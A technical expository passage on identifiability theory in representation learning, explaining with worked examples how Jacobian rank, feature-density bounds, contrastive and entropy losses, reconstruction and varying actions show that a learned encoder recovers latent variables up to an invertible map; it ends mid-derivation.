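# Jacobian arguments that a learned encoder recovers latent variables up to an invertible map

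## Latent variables, encoders and the Jacobian

Representation learning is the part of machine learning that trains a function to turn raw data, such as images or sensor readings, into a short list of numbers called features. A latent variable model gives one account of what those features should be, by assuming that a few unobserved quantities generate every observation. In a rendered picture, for example, the position and colour of the object and the direction of the light determine every pixel. Identifiability theory, which grew out of factor analysis in statistics, studies whether those quantities can be recovered from the observations alone, and how much ambiguity remains.

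A common argument that an encoder recovers the latent variables uses the Jacobian matrix of the map from latent variables to features, which describes how each feature responds to a small change in each latent variable. If every small change in the latent variables changes the features to first order, the map is invertible near each point. Under further conditions the whole map is invertible, so the features are the latent variables expressed in a different coordinate system.

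### The mixing function, the encoder and their composition

Let z = (z₁, …, zₙ) be the n latent variables and x the observation, which usually has far more than n coordinates. The mixing function f maps latents to observations, so x = f(z). The latents are unobserved and f is unknown. Training produces an encoder g, usually a neural network, that maps x to m features. The composition h = g∘f, defined by h(z) = g(f(z)), maps latents directly to features.

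*Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) treats studying h = g ∘ f as a mathematical convenience, since training requires no knowledge of the mixing function f or the true factors z. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) analyses a loss for training on pairs of an image x and an altered copy x̃. The loss is the average of ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² minus the entropy of g(x), which measures how widely the features spread. Substituting x = f(z) and x̃ = f(z̃) gives the same value as the average of ‖h(z) − h(z̃)‖² minus the entropy of h(z). A proof can therefore derive what minimising the loss implies for h, even though training uses only the images.

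All this presupposes that f loses nothing. If two latent states produce the same picture, no encoder can tell them apart. That is why Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, a study of encoders that learn to predict the effects of actions, assume an invertible observation map from the start. When f is invertible onto its image, g = h∘f⁻¹ on the data, and each encoder corresponds to exactly one h. (Readers who go to the papers should watch the letters. Von Kügelgen and colleagues use f and g as here, while Zimmermann and colleagues swap them.)

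### Injectivity, rank and determinant

A map is injective if different inputs always give different outputs, and surjective if it reaches every point of its target. As a map from the plane to itself, (z₁, z₂) ↦ (exp(z₁), z₂) is injective but not surjective, because exp(z₁) is always positive. The map (z₁, z₂) ↦ (z₁³ − z₁, z₂) reaches every point of the plane but is not injective, because z₁ = −1, 0 and 1 all give a first coordinate of 0.

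A bijection is both injective and surjective, and a diffeomorphism is a smooth bijection whose inverse is also smooth. The map (z₁, z₂) ↦ (z₁ + z₂², z₂) is a diffeomorphism of the plane, and its inverse sends (u, v) to (u − v², v). A smooth bijection can also have an inverse that isn't smooth. For example, (z₁, z₂) ↦ (z₁³, z₂) is a smooth bijection of the plane, but its inverse involves a cube root, which has infinite slope at zero.

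The Jacobian J_h(z) is the m-by-n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the partial derivative of the i-th feature with respect to z_j. For h(z) = (z₁ + z₂², z₂), its rows are (1, 2z₂) and (0, 1). The rank of the matrix is the number of linearly independent columns. Full rank means rank n, so moving z in any direction changes the features to first order. When m = n, full rank is equivalent to a nonzero determinant. A two-by-two matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) has determinant ad − bc, so the Jacobian in the example has determinant 1 at every z.

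The map (z₁ + z₂, 2z₁ + 2z₂) has a Jacobian with rows (1, 1) and (2, 2), so its determinant is 0 and its rank is 1. Raising z₁ and lowering z₂ by the same amount changes neither output, so the outputs don't determine the latent variables. However, a zero determinant does not always mean that information is lost. The map (z₁³, z₂) is injective even though its determinant, 3z₁², is zero wherever z₁ = 0. Its inverse exists but is not smooth where the first output is 0.

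### A worked example

Suppose two latent variables drive three sensors, with

f(z₁, z₂) = (exp(z₁), z₂, z₁ + z₂),

and suppose training has produced the encoder

g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ cos x₂, x₁ sin x₂).

The mixing function is injective, since the first two sensors already determine both latents. The composition is

h(z₁, z₂) = (exp(z₁) cos z₂, exp(z₁) sin z₂).

The chain rule gives its Jacobian as a matrix product:

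J_h(z) = J_g(f(z)) J_f(z).

At z = (0, 0), the sensors read (1, 0, 0). At this point, J_f has rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and J_g has rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Their product J_g J_f is the identity matrix, which has determinant 1. At z = (ln 2, π/2), the product has rows (0, −2) and (2, 0), so its determinant is 4. In general, the determinant is exp(2z₁), which is never zero.

The absolute value of the determinant is the factor by which h scales small areas, and a negative determinant would mean that h also flips orientation. A square of side 0.01 with its lower corner at (0, 0) has area 0.0001, and its image under h has area 0.000101. If the corner is at (ln 2, π/2) instead, the image has area 0.000404. The ratios to the original area are 1.01 and 4.04, slightly more than the determinants 1 and 4, because the square has a finite size. They approach the determinants as the square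 shrinks.

Neither factor in the product is square, so neither has a determinant. J_g maps one direction of sensor space to zero, as any linear map from three dimensions to two must. The product still has full rank here because no change in the latents moves the sensors purely in that direction. If the encoder instead output the third sensor twice, (x₃, x₃), its composition with the same f would have a Jacobian with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), whose determinant is zero everywhere. A well-behaved mixing function therefore doesn't guarantee that the Jacobian of h has full rank, so the argument must show that something in the training does.

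Full rank matters because of the inverse function theorem. *The Inverse Function Theorem*, a set of University of Pennsylvania course notes, states it for a map with continuous first derivatives between open sets of n-dimensional space. If the Jacobian is invertible at a point p, the map has an inverse between some open set around p and some open set around the image of p. The inverse also has continuous first derivatives, and its Jacobian is the matrix inverse of the original Jacobian. At (ln 2, π/2) in the example, the local inverse has a Jacobian with rows (0, ½) and (−½, 0), and it shrinks areas by a factor of 4. When there are more features than latents, full rank still gives a smooth map that undoes h near the point.

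A map that is smoothly invertible near every point is called a local diffeomorphism. The example map is one, but it is not injective on the whole plane, because (z₁, z₂) and (z₁, z₂ + 2π) have the same features.

### Identifiability up to a class of maps

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) uses the statistical definition of identifiability, under which a model is identifiable if different parameter values never give the same distribution of observations. Its counterexample is a simulated coin that lands heads when z, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, is positive. The probability of heads depends only on μ/σ, so no number of tosses can determine μ and σ individually.

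For latent variables the useful notion is looser, because some ambiguity nearly always remains. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, fix a class of maps and count the latents as identified up to that class if h = g∘f belongs to it. An identifiability theorem then asserts this for every encoder that reaches the optimum of the loss. The smaller the class, the stronger the theorem. Joshi and colleagues use an electrical circuit as an example, in which the ambient temperature T and the current I can vary freely. With z = (T, I), the usual classes look like this:

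| Class | Form of h | Possible features |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible map | a diffeomorphism onto its image | (T + I², I) |
| Affine | Az + b, with A an invertible matrix | (T + 2I + 1, T − I) |
| Orthogonal | Qz, with Q a rotation or reflection | (0.6T + 0.8I, −0.8T + 0.6I) |
| Permutation with one-variable rescaling | each feature an invertible function of one latent, in any order | (−3I, 2T) |

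Each of the first three classes contains the next. The last class does not fit this nesting, because rescaling changes lengths and a curved rescaling is not affine. It shares only permutations with sign flips with the orthogonal maps. For most purposes it still belongs at the strong end, because it is the only class that guarantees that each feature depends on a single latent variable.

The class of maps a theorem establishes depends heavily on its assumptions about the latents. Zimmermann and colleagues get an orthogonal map, times a constant, when the latents are uniformly distributed on a sphere and the similarity built into the loss matches the true distribution of pairs. For a convex region of Euclidean space they get an affine map, which they narrow to permutations and sign flips for a special family of pair distributions. The orthogonal ambiguity was already known in Gaussian factor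 analysis. As Hyvärinen and colleagues explain, the density of independent Gaussian latents of equal variance depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the latents and counter-rotating the mixing matrix leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. The ambiguity is far worse when f is a general nonlinear function and the samples are independent.

Papers define "strong identifiability" differently. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), a paper on interpretability methods for language models, uses the term for recovery up to a scaled permutation and an offset, and "weak" for recovery up to a matrix and an offset. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, reserve "strong" for the case where each observation has one latent code and no ambiguity remains. They also show that flexible nonlinear models can achieve this, for instance by fixing the distribution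 of the latents before training the generator on data from several environments. This result seems to conflict with the view of Joshi and colleagues that a permutation with rescaling is the most a theorem can guarantee.

Sometimes only part of the latent vector is of interest. Split z into a content block c, its first n_c coordinates, and a remainder s, the style. In the definition that von Kügelgen and colleagues give, an encoder g block-identifies c if there is an invertible function h_c from n_c-dimensional space to itself such that

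the first n_c coordinates of g(x) equal h_c(c).

These features keep all the information in c because h_c is invertible, and they do not depend on s because h_c takes only c as input. The components of c may be mixed in any invertible way. For example, if c is an object's three-dimensional position and s is its colour, each of the three features may combine all three position coordinates, but changing only the colour must leave the features unchanged. When the block is the whole of z, the definition reduces to the first row of the table.

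### Why interpretability depends on the class

Interpretability research tries to determine what the internal quantities of a trained network represent. The word "feature" has several meanings in this field, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions in activation space and components of circuits. Interpreting any of these as a latent variable requires a statement about h.

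The circuit encoder might have a unit whose output rises with the current. If theory guarantees recovery up to permutation and rescaling, that output is the current on another scale. If the guarantee is only affine, the output is some weighted sum of current and temperature, and a second training run that reaches the same loss may weight them differently. If the guarantee is only that h is invertible, the features together determine both latents, but the single unit cannot be interpreted on its own.

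Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, link the kind of recovery to "polysemantic" neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Recovery up to an arbitrary linear map almost certainly produces such neurons, while recovery up to permutation and scaling matches each neuron to one latent. They used synthetic data to train encoders that differed only in their final activation function. All the encoders recovered the latents almost perfectly up to a linear map, but neurons lined up with individual latents only when the latents were sparse and the outputs could not go negative.

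A probe, a small model trained to predict a known quantity from the features, can predict temperature accurately from any of the affine codes in the table, so accurate decoding is not enough to identify the latent variables. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes accessibility, where a decoder recovers a feature's value, from identification, where the data determine the feature's direction, and a feature can be accessible without being identified.

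Researchers disagree somewhat about how much identifiability is needed. Hyvärinen and colleagues consider it futile to interpret the quantities in an unidentifiable model. Xi and Bloem-Reddy think it depends on the task, and that a weak guarantee is enough if the task has the same answer under every map the guarantee allows. For example, identifiability up to orthogonal maps is enough for finding an observation's nearest neighbours, because these maps preserve distances, but it is not enough for naming a unit "current". The task-based view seems more useful, and it also shows what a given theorem can be used for. Xi and Bloem-Reddy also caution that any claim to recover the true latents assumes that such latents exist and that the model contains the process that generated the data. The Jacobian argument assumes that x = f(z) and cannot test this assumption.

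### The argument in three steps

1. **Show full rank.** J_h must have rank n at every latent point. Since f and z are out of reach, the evidence has to come from what training achieves, such as the distribution of the features or accurate reconstruction of the data. The inverse function theorem then makes h invertible near each point.
2. **Pass from local to global.** Something must rule out two distant latent points with the same features, like the pair 2π apart in the worked example. Only then is h injective.
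3. **State what remains ambiguous.** At this stage h is an unknown invertible map, and shrinking the class takes further assumptions. Liu and colleagues, for instance, require 2n + 1 actions that change the dynamics of the n latents in sufficiently different ways, and with that they get down to a permutation and one invertible function per latent.

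## Full rank from the distribution of the features

The distribution of the features can show that the determinant of J_h is nonzero. The determinant cannot be computed directly, but the features are available in any quantity. The argument needs as many features as latents (m = n), so that J_h is square. Where the determinant is zero, h squeezes probability into a vanishing volume, and the density of the features goes to infinity. If the density is bounded, the determinant is therefore nonzero everywhere.

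### The change-of-variables bound

Let p be the probability density of the latents and q the density of the features h(z), also called the pushforward density. A small region of volume V around a latent point z has probability of about p(z)V. The map h spreads this probability over a region of volume |det J_h(z)|V, so the point z contributes p(z)/|det J_h(z)| to the density at its feature value. If several latent points have the same feature value w, their contributions add up:

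q(w) = sum of p(z)/|det J_h(z)| over all z with h(z) = w.

The formula holds for every w outside a set of volume zero, provided that q exists. No term in the sum is negative, so q(w) is at least as large as any one of them. Rearranging gives

|det J_h(z)| ≥ p(z)/q(h(z)).

For example, if the latent density at z is 0.5 and the feature density never exceeds 10, the determinant at z is at least 0.05 in absolute value.

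The earlier example h(z₁, z₂) = (exp(z₁) cos z₂, exp(z₁) sin z₂), with determinant exp(2z₁), shows how tight the bound is. Let z₁ be uniform on (0, 1) and z₂ uniform on (0, 4π), independently, so that p = 1/(4π) ≈ 0.0796. Since z₂ goes round the circle twice, almost every feature value comes from two latent points. At z = (0.5, 1) the determinant is e ≈ 2.718. This point and (0.5, 1 + 2π), which has the same feature value, each contribute 0.0293 to the feature density, so q ≈ 0.0585. The bound is 0.0796/0.0585 ≈ 1.36, half the determinant. It would equal the determinant if each feature value came from a single latent point.

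In this example q never exceeds 1/(2π) and the determinant never falls below 1, but h is still two-to-one. A bounded feature density proves that h is invertible near each latent point. It does not prove that h is injective. (A proposition that von Kügelgen and colleagues quote from Zimmermann and colleagues claims more, namely that h is a bijection.)

### Proof

Suppose that h has continuous first derivatives on an open set of latent points, that p is continuous with p(z₀) > 0, and that q is at most a constant C in a neighbourhood of h(z₀). Then |det J_h(z₀)| ≥ p(z₀)/C > 0.

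1. **Points with a nonzero determinant.** Let z be such a point, close to z₀ or equal to it. By the inverse function theorem, h maps a small ball around z one-to-one onto an open set. The ball alone contributes p/|det J_h| to the density there, and the density is at most C. By continuity, |det J_h(z)| ≥ p(z)/C. If the determinant at z₀ is nonzero, this is already the claim.
2. **A zero determinant at z₀, with nonzero determinants arbitrarily close by.** Take a sequence of these nearby points that converges to z₀. By step 1, their determinants are at least p(z)/C in absolute value, and this tends to p(z₀)/C > 0. But the first derivatives are continuous, so the determinants must tend to the value at z₀, which is zero. This is a contradiction.
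3. **A zero determinant on a whole ball around z₀.** Now there are no nearby points to which step 1 applies. Sard's theorem fills the gap: the image of the set where the determinant vanishes has volume zero. The ball has positive probability, and h sends all of it into a set of volume zero. A distribution that does this has no density, which contradicts the assumption that q exists.

Sard's theorem is easy to motivate when the two dimensions are equal. A unit cube of latent space can be divided into Nⁿ small cubes of side 1/N. If a small cube contains a point where the Jacobian determinant of h is zero, the linear approximation to h at that point maps the cube into a hyperplane, with an error much smaller than 1/N when N is large. The cube's image under h therefore fits in a slab of volume at most δ/Nⁿ, where δ tends to zero as N grows. There are at most Nⁿ such slabs, so their total volume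 is at most δ, and the image of the points with zero determinant has volume zero.

The encoder that outputs the same sensor twice is an example of the third case. Its features (x₃, x₃) all lie on a diagonal line, which has zero area, so they have no two-dimensional density.

### Folds and flat points

Let a single latent variable be uniform on (−1, 1), so that p = 1/2, and let h(z) = z³. The derivative 3z² is zero at z = 0. Each feature value w comes from one latent point, the cube root of w, which gives

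q(w) = 1/(6|w|^(2/3)).

The density is about 17 at w = 0.001 and about 1,667 at w = 0.000001. For h(z) = z², each w between 0 and 1 comes from two latent points, √w and −√w. Each point contributes 1/(4√w) to the density, so q(w) = 1/(2√w), which also goes to infinity as w approaches 0.

The same happens with two latents. Let z be uniform on the square (−1, 1)², with density p = 1/4, and let h(z₁, z₂) = (z₁², z₂). This map folds the square along the line z₁ = 0, where its Jacobian determinant 2z₁ vanishes. Each feature value with w₁ > 0 comes from two latent points, so the features have density q(w₁, w₂) = 1/(4√w₁), which tends to infinity at every point of the edge w₁ = 0.

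Local boundedness excludes all three cases because it requires q to be bounded on a neighbourhood of each feature value, and changing q on a set of volume zero cannot remove the blow-up. Requiring q to be finite almost everywhere excludes nothing, because a function that integrates to 1 cannot be infinite on a set of positive volume. Requiring q to be finite at every point does not help either, because changing a density at one point does not change the distribution, so one can set q(0) = 1 in the z³ example.

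Zimmermann and colleagues call a density regular if it is continuous and takes only finite values, which implies local boundedness. Von Kügelgen and colleagues require only values strictly between zero and infinity, which does not imply it. This weaker condition is enough in their application because the feature density there is constant.

The feature density must be bounded near each value that h takes, but it may blow up elsewhere. For example, if z is uniform on (0, 1) instead of (−1, 1), the map z² is injective and has a positive derivative everywhere. The feature density is 1/(2√w) for both intervals, so a histogram of the features would look the same. But no point in (0, 1) has the feature value 0, so the density blows up only at a value outside the range of h.

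To conclude that J_h has full rank everywhere, one also needs the latent density p to be positive at every latent point. Let p(z) = (3/2)z² on (−1, 1) and h(z) = z³. Then the feature density q(w) is 1/2 for every w other than 0, so the features are exactly uniform, but the derivative of h is zero at z = 0. The bound still holds there, but only as 0 ≥ 0. Von Kügelgen and colleagues assume a smooth latent density that is positive almost everywhere, which this example satisfies.

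### Uniform features from maximum entropy

A uniform distribution on the unit cube (0, 1)ⁿ has density 1, so the bound becomes |det J_h(z)| ≥ p(z). The premise therefore holds for any training objective that makes the features uniform. One such objective maximises the entropy of the features, H = −∫ q log q, among encoders whose features stay inside the cube.

No distribution on the cube has more entropy than the uniform one, whose entropy is 0. The proof uses the inequality log t ≤ t − 1, which is an equality only at t = 1. Setting t = 1/q and integrating over the region where q is positive gives

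H = ∫ q log(1/q) ≤ ∫ q(1/q − 1) = (volume of the region) − 1 ≤ 0.

The entropy H equals 0 only if q equals 1 wherever it is positive and the region fills the cube up to a set of volume zero. The uniform distribution is therefore the only maximiser. The density 1/(2√w) from the squaring map has entropy log 2 − 1, or about −0.307.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues use this fact in their loss, which is the squared distance within pairs minus entropy. The loss cannot be below 0, and it equals 0 only if the features are identical within each pair and uniformly distributed overall. An encoder that minimises the loss is therefore guaranteed to have uniform features only if some encoder reaches 0. Von Kügelgen and colleagues use the Darmois construction to prove that such an encoder exists.

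For latents that both images in a pair share, the construction works one coordinate at a time. The first feature is the probability that the first latent variable falls below its observed value. The second is the same probability for the second latent variable, given the value of the first, and so on. For example, let z₁ be uniform on (0, 1) and, given z₁, let z₂ be uniform on (0, 1 + z₁). The construction gives

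(z₁, z₂) ↦ (z₁, z₂/(1 + z₁)),

which is uniform on the unit square. In general the Jacobian is triangular and has the conditional densities on its diagonal. Their product is p(z), so the determinant equals p(z), exactly the value that the bound gives when q = 1. In the example it is 1/(1 + z₁). The encoder that achieves this first undoes f and then applies the construction, so the class of encoders has to be rich enough to contain it.

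Adding an entropy term to a loss does not always make the features uniform. Liu and colleagues train an encoder to predict its next features from the previous features and an action, and they subtract λ times the entropy H of the next features from the prediction loss. At any optimum the prediction loss itself contains an entropy term. It equals H, minus the information that the previous features and the action carry about the next features, plus a non-negative term for errors in the predicted distribution. The full objective is therefore

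−(information) + (prediction mismatch) − (λ − 1)H.

At λ = 1 the entropy cancels, and only λ > 1 favours uniform features. Even then, the features are guaranteed to be uniform only if one encoder can bring all three terms to their best possible values at once.

That is a strong requirement here. The prediction model treats the features as independent given the past, and the theorem of Liu and colleagues concludes that each feature is a function of a single latent variable. Features that are uniform on the cube are statistically independent, so the latents at any given time would also have to be independent, but two latents that depend on the same earlier variable usually aren't. Liu and colleagues' proof of full rank relies on variation between actions, not on the density bound.

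### Uniform features from the contrastive loss

Entropy is hard to estimate in many dimensions, so in practice many methods use a contrastive loss. The encoder learns to give similar features to two related observations, called a positive pair, and different features to unrelated ones, called negative samples. In the common InfoNCE loss, let y and ỹ be the features of a positive pair and y₁, …, y_M the features of M negative samples. All of them have length 1, so they lie on the unit sphere in m dimensions. The loss is the average of

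−log [exp(y·ỹ/τ) / (exp(y·ỹ/τ) + Σᵢ exp(y·yᵢ/τ))],

where the "temperature" τ is a positive constant. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, derive its limit. The logarithm splits the loss into −y·ỹ/τ and the log of the denominator. After division by M, the positive pair's own term in the denominator vanishes as M grows, and the sum over the negatives becomes an average over the whole feature distribution. As M tends to infinity, the loss minus log M therefore tends to

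−(1/τ) E[y·ỹ] + E log E′ exp(y·y′/τ),

where E averages over positive pairs or single features and E′ averages over an independent feature y′. The first term measures alignment and is smallest when both members of every pair have the same features. The second measures uniformity. Wang and Isola prove that encoders with perfectly uniform features minimise it exactly, if such encoders exist.

They also show that the deviation from the limit shrinks at the rate 1/√M, so making it ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many negatives. Some systems use 65,536 negatives, which makes 1/√M equal to 1/256.

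The exponential in the uniformity term matters. Simply minimising the average dot product between independent features would not be enough, because every distribution with mean zero does that. Some values on the circle, with τ = 1, illustrate this:

| Features | Average dot product | Uniformity term |
|---|---|---|
| All at one point | 1 | 1 |
| Half at each of two opposite points | 0 | 0.434 |
| Uniform on the circle | 0 | 0.236 |

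The average dot product does not distinguish the last two rows, although features at two points have no density on the circle and cannot satisfy the bound's premise.

On a sphere, the bound applies with surface area in place of volume. The sphere in m dimensions has m − 1 free coordinates, so the latents must have the same number. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore place the latents on a sphere of the same dimension. If latents and features are both uniform on the unit sphere, the determinant is at least 1 in absolute value everywhere. This again gives only local invertibility. For example, doubling the angle on the circle maps uniform latents to uniform features and has derivative 2, but it sends opposite points to the same feature.

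The result about each term separately does not show what minimises their sum. In the setting of von Kügelgen and colleagues, positive pairs share their content exactly, so an encoder of the content can be both perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform. Zimmermann and colleagues instead assume that the two members of a pair have different latents, and that any two latent points can form a pair. Perfect alignment would then make the encoder constant, and therefore not uniform, so the two terms conflict.

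They resolve the conflict by analysing the sum directly. When the latents are uniform, the limiting loss equals, up to a constant, the cross-entropy between the true distribution of pairs and the one the encoder implies. A sufficiently flexible encoder minimises this loss by matching the two distributions, which forces h to preserve dot products up to a constant factor. The features are then uniform because h rotates or reflects uniform latents and perhaps rescales them. Uniformity here follows from recovering the latents, and the proof doesn't need the density bound.

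The link between the contrastive loss and uniform features is also weaker on a cube than on a sphere. Zimmermann and colleagues extend the limit to convex regions, with a distance in place of the dot product, but a region with edges lacks the symmetry of a sphere. For features in (0, 1), with the squared distance and τ = 1, the uniformity term is about −0.151 when the features are uniform and about −0.380 when half the features are near 0 and half near 1. The second value is lower, so this term alone favours features that pile up at the ends. The loss of von Kügelgen and colleagues avoids the problem because it contains the entropy itself, but an InfoNCE loss at a fixed temperature only approximates that loss.

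### Data, optimum and attainability

Assuming exactly uniform features requires three idealisations, one of which is infinite data. Wang and Isola point out that an encoder trained on altered copies of a finite set of images cannot be both perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform. Perfect alignment gives all copies of an image the same features, so a million images yield at most a million distinct feature vectors, and a distribution over finitely many points has no density.

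Uniform features must also be attainable. Wang and Isola show that perfectly uniform encoders exist when the data have a bounded density in a space of at least m − 1 dimensions. Images generated by a few latents lie on a low-dimensional surface in pixel space and have no density there, so one has to check the condition in latent space instead. Their result also allows any measurable encoder, even a discontinuous one, whereas the Jacobian argument needs a differentiable one.

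The third idealisation is that training reaches the global optimum exactly, and even small errors matter. Let z be uniform on (0, 1) and let h be increasing, so that the entropy of the features is the average of log h′(z). Let h′ equal 1/0.99 everywhere except within 0.01 of z = 1/2, where it falls linearly to zero at the midpoint. The entropy is about −0.00995, within 0.01 of the maximum, although the derivative at the midpoint is zero. A narrower dip brings the entropy arbitrarily close to the maximum, so a zero determinant remains possible at any entropy below the maximum.

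A nearly maximal entropy limits how common small determinants are, at least when h is injective and the latents are uniform on the unit cube. Let D = |det J_h(z)|, and let δ be the gap between the entropy and its maximum. The average of −log D is then δ, and the average of D is the volume of the image of h, which is at most 1. So D − 1 − log D, which is never negative, has an average of at most δ. It exceeds 1.40 wherever D is below 0.1, so such points make up at most δ/1.40 of latent space, or about 0.7% when δ = 0.01.

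## Full rank from reconstruction and from changing conditions

The density argument requires as many features as latents, and it gives no guarantee at any particular point if the entropy is below its maximum. Full rank can also follow from accurate reconstruction of the data, or from changes in the latents' distribution across environments, time periods or actions.

### Exact reconstruction

An autoencoder trains an encoder g and a decoder f̂ together so that f̂(g(x)) is close to x. Suppose f̂(g(x)) = x for every x that the mixing function can produce. If two observations x and x′ have the same features, then x = f̂(g(x)) = f̂(g(x′)) = x′. The encoder is therefore injective on the data, and h is injective if f is. This argument applies to distant points as well as close ones, so it requires no separate step from local to global injectivity. It also holds when the number of features exceeds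 n.

Full rank involves derivatives. Substituting x = f(z) gives f̂(h(z)) = f(z), and the chain rule turns this into

J_f̂(h(z)) J_h(z) = J_f(z).

A product of matrices cannot have a higher rank than any of its factors, so if J_f has rank n, then J_h has rank n too. Equivalently, in observation space, J_g v is nonzero for every direction v tangent to the data at x, meaning every direction in which some small change in the latents moves the observation. This follows from J_f̂ J_g v = v. The encoder's Jacobian J_g may still be zero along directions that lead away from the data.

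This derivation requires the mixing function f to have a full-rank Jacobian and the decoder f̂ to be differentiable, and it fails if either condition is dropped. With one latent, let x = f(z) = z³ and let g and f̂ both be the identity. Reconstruction is exact and h(z) = z³ is injective, but h does not have full rank at z = 0 because the derivative of f is zero there. For the second condition, let x = z, g(x) = x³ and f̂ be the cube root. Reconstruction is again exact and h is the same, but f̂ is not differentiable at 0, where its slope is infinite.

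In the three-sensor example from the beginning, the encoder gives (z₁, z₂) and (z₁, z₂ + 2π) the same features, but the second and third sensors each read 2π higher at the second point, so no decoder can reproduce the readings at both points. If z₂ stays between −π and π, a decoder can reproduce the readings by computing the length r and angle θ of the feature vector and outputting (r, θ, ln r + θ).

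Sometimes no continuous encoder and decoder can reconstruct the data exactly. For example, images of an object turning through a full circle form a closed loop. A single continuous feature must rise from its minimum to its maximum along one side of the loop and fall back along the other, so it takes the same value at two different images, and no decoder can reconstruct both from that value. *Autoencoding Dynamics* (2025) extends this result to closed data manifolds of any dimension when the number of features equals that dimension. It also shows that exact reconstruction remains possible on almost all of the manifold.

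### Approximate reconstruction

Training usually leaves some reconstruction error. If the error is at most ε at every observation, then by the triangle inequality, two observations with the same features lie within 2ε of each other. In the sensor example, the two readings are 2π√2 ≈ 8.9 apart, so every decoder has an error of at least 4.4 on one of them. If the maximum error is small, the encoder therefore cannot map distant observations to the same features.

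It does not exclude a zero derivative. Let x = z be uniform on (0, 1), and let the encoder be constant between 0.45 and 0.55 and strictly increasing elsewhere. The best decoder outputs 0.5 at the constant value and inverts the encoder everywhere else. Its mean squared error is 0.000083, a thousandth of the variance of x. The autoencoder explains 99.9% of the variance, yet the encoder's derivative is zero on a tenth of the latent space. (This decoder jumps at one feature value, but a steep continuous decoder does almost as well.)

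Full rank survives if the derivatives of the reconstruction are accurate too. Suppose that J_f̂ J_g v differs from v by at most δ‖v‖ for every tangent direction v, with δ < 1, and that the decoder stretches no direction by more than a factor K. Then

‖J_g v‖ ≥ (1 − δ)‖v‖/K.

With δ = 0.2 and K = 4, the encoder shrinks no tangent direction by more than a factor of 5. But the usual reconstruction loss compares only values, not derivatives. *Learning Tangent Bundles and Characteristic Classes with Autoencoder Atlases* (2026) studies a related problem for several autoencoders that cover overlapping parts of the data. It proves that small reconstruction errors do not change whether switching from one autoencoder's features to another's flips orientation. The proof assumes that the Jacobians of these switches stay non-degenerate.

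Some training penalties can prevent full rank. *Bi-Lipschitz Autoencoder With Injectivity Guarantee* (2026) describes the contractive autoencoder, whose loss includes the sum of the squared entries of J_g. If the encoder and decoder both multiply a data direction of variance σ² by the same weight c, the loss with penalty strength κ is σ²(1 − c²)² + κc². Its minimum is at c² = 1 − κ/(2σ²), or at c = 0 if that expression is negative. With κ = 0.1, a direction of variance 1 has c² = 0.95, while a direction of variance 0.04 has c = 0, so the encoder discards it. A bi-Lipschitz encoder avoids this because it keeps distances between features within fixed factors of the distances between observations. The lower factor prevents the encoder from merging distinct points or flattening tangent directions.

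### The proof from changing actions

Many encoders have no decoder. Liu and colleagues use a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts features rather than observations, and derive full rank from how actions change the latents.

Suppose the features keep all the information that the latents carry about which action preceded them. Then the ratio of the latent densities under two actions depends only on the features. So if this ratio changes to first order along some direction, the Jacobian of h cannot map that direction to zero.

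For the proof, let z be the current latents, z⁻ the previous latents and a the action between them, and let y = h(z) and y⁻ = h(z⁻). Liu and colleagues assume that the current latents are independent given z⁻ and a, so log p(z | z⁻, a) is a sum of terms ℓᵢ(zᵢ, a), one for each latent. These terms also depend on z⁻, which stays fixed below.

At an optimum that attains the lower bound of their loss, features and latents have the same mutual information with the past:

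I(y; y⁻, a) = I(z; z⁻, a).

Since features are functions of latents, I(y; z⁻, a) lies between these two quantities and must equal both. It follows that, given y, the rest of z adds nothing about z⁻ and a, and that y⁻ predicts y as well as z⁻ does. With Bayes' rule, these facts give

p(z | z⁻, a)/p(z) = q(y | y⁻, a)/q(y),

where q denotes densities of the features. Now take logarithms and subtract the equation for a reference action a₀ from the equation for another action a_r. The terms p(z) and q(y) do not depend on the action, so they cancel:

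Σᵢ [ℓᵢ(zᵢ, a_r) − ℓᵢ(zᵢ, a₀)] = log q(y | y⁻, a_r) − log q(y | y⁻, a₀).

Differentiate both sides with respect to z. The left side gives a vector v_r, whose i-th entry is ℓᵢ′(zᵢ, a_r) − ℓᵢ′(zᵢ, a₀). By the chain rule, the right side gives J_h(z)ᵀu_r, where u_r is the gradient of the right side with respect to y. Placing the vectors for 2n actions side by side yields

V = J_hᵀ U.

The variation condition concerns a 2n-by-2n matrix L whose r-th column lists the n differences in the first derivatives ℓᵢ′, followed by the n differences in the second derivatives ℓᵢ″. Liu and colleagues assume that at every z there are 2n + 1 actions that make L invertible. The first n rows of L form V, so V has rank n. J_hᵀ is a factor of V, which gives n = rank V ≤ rank J_h ≤ n, so J_h has full rank.

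The derivation has a gap, because the gradient u_r need not exist. One example has a single latent z, h(z) = z³, and two actions that give z a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean 0 or 1. V is not zero, and no information is lost because h is invertible. The log-ratio of the densities is z − 1/2. As a function of the feature y = z³, it is y^(1/3) − 1/2, which has infinite slope at y = 0. But the derivative of h is zero at z = 0. The theorem assumes that the encoder and mixing function are smooth, but not that the feature density is differentiable.

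The gap can be closed at the assumed optimum, because the feature density there equals the density of the learned transition model, which is differentiable if, for example, the model is Gaussian. The density bound also closes the gap wherever the latent density is continuous and positive, because the theorem requires an entropy weight λ > 1 and therefore uniform features. In that setting, the actions are needed to separate the latents from one another, but not for full rank.

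### From full rank to single latents

Since J_h has full rank, h has a local inverse T, so that zᵢ = Tᵢ(y). The learned transition model treats the features as independent given the past. At the optimum, log q(y | y⁻, a) is therefore a sum of functions of one feature each, and its mixed derivative with respect to two different features y_j and y_k is zero. Applying the same derivative to the left side of the difference equation gives, for each action a_r,

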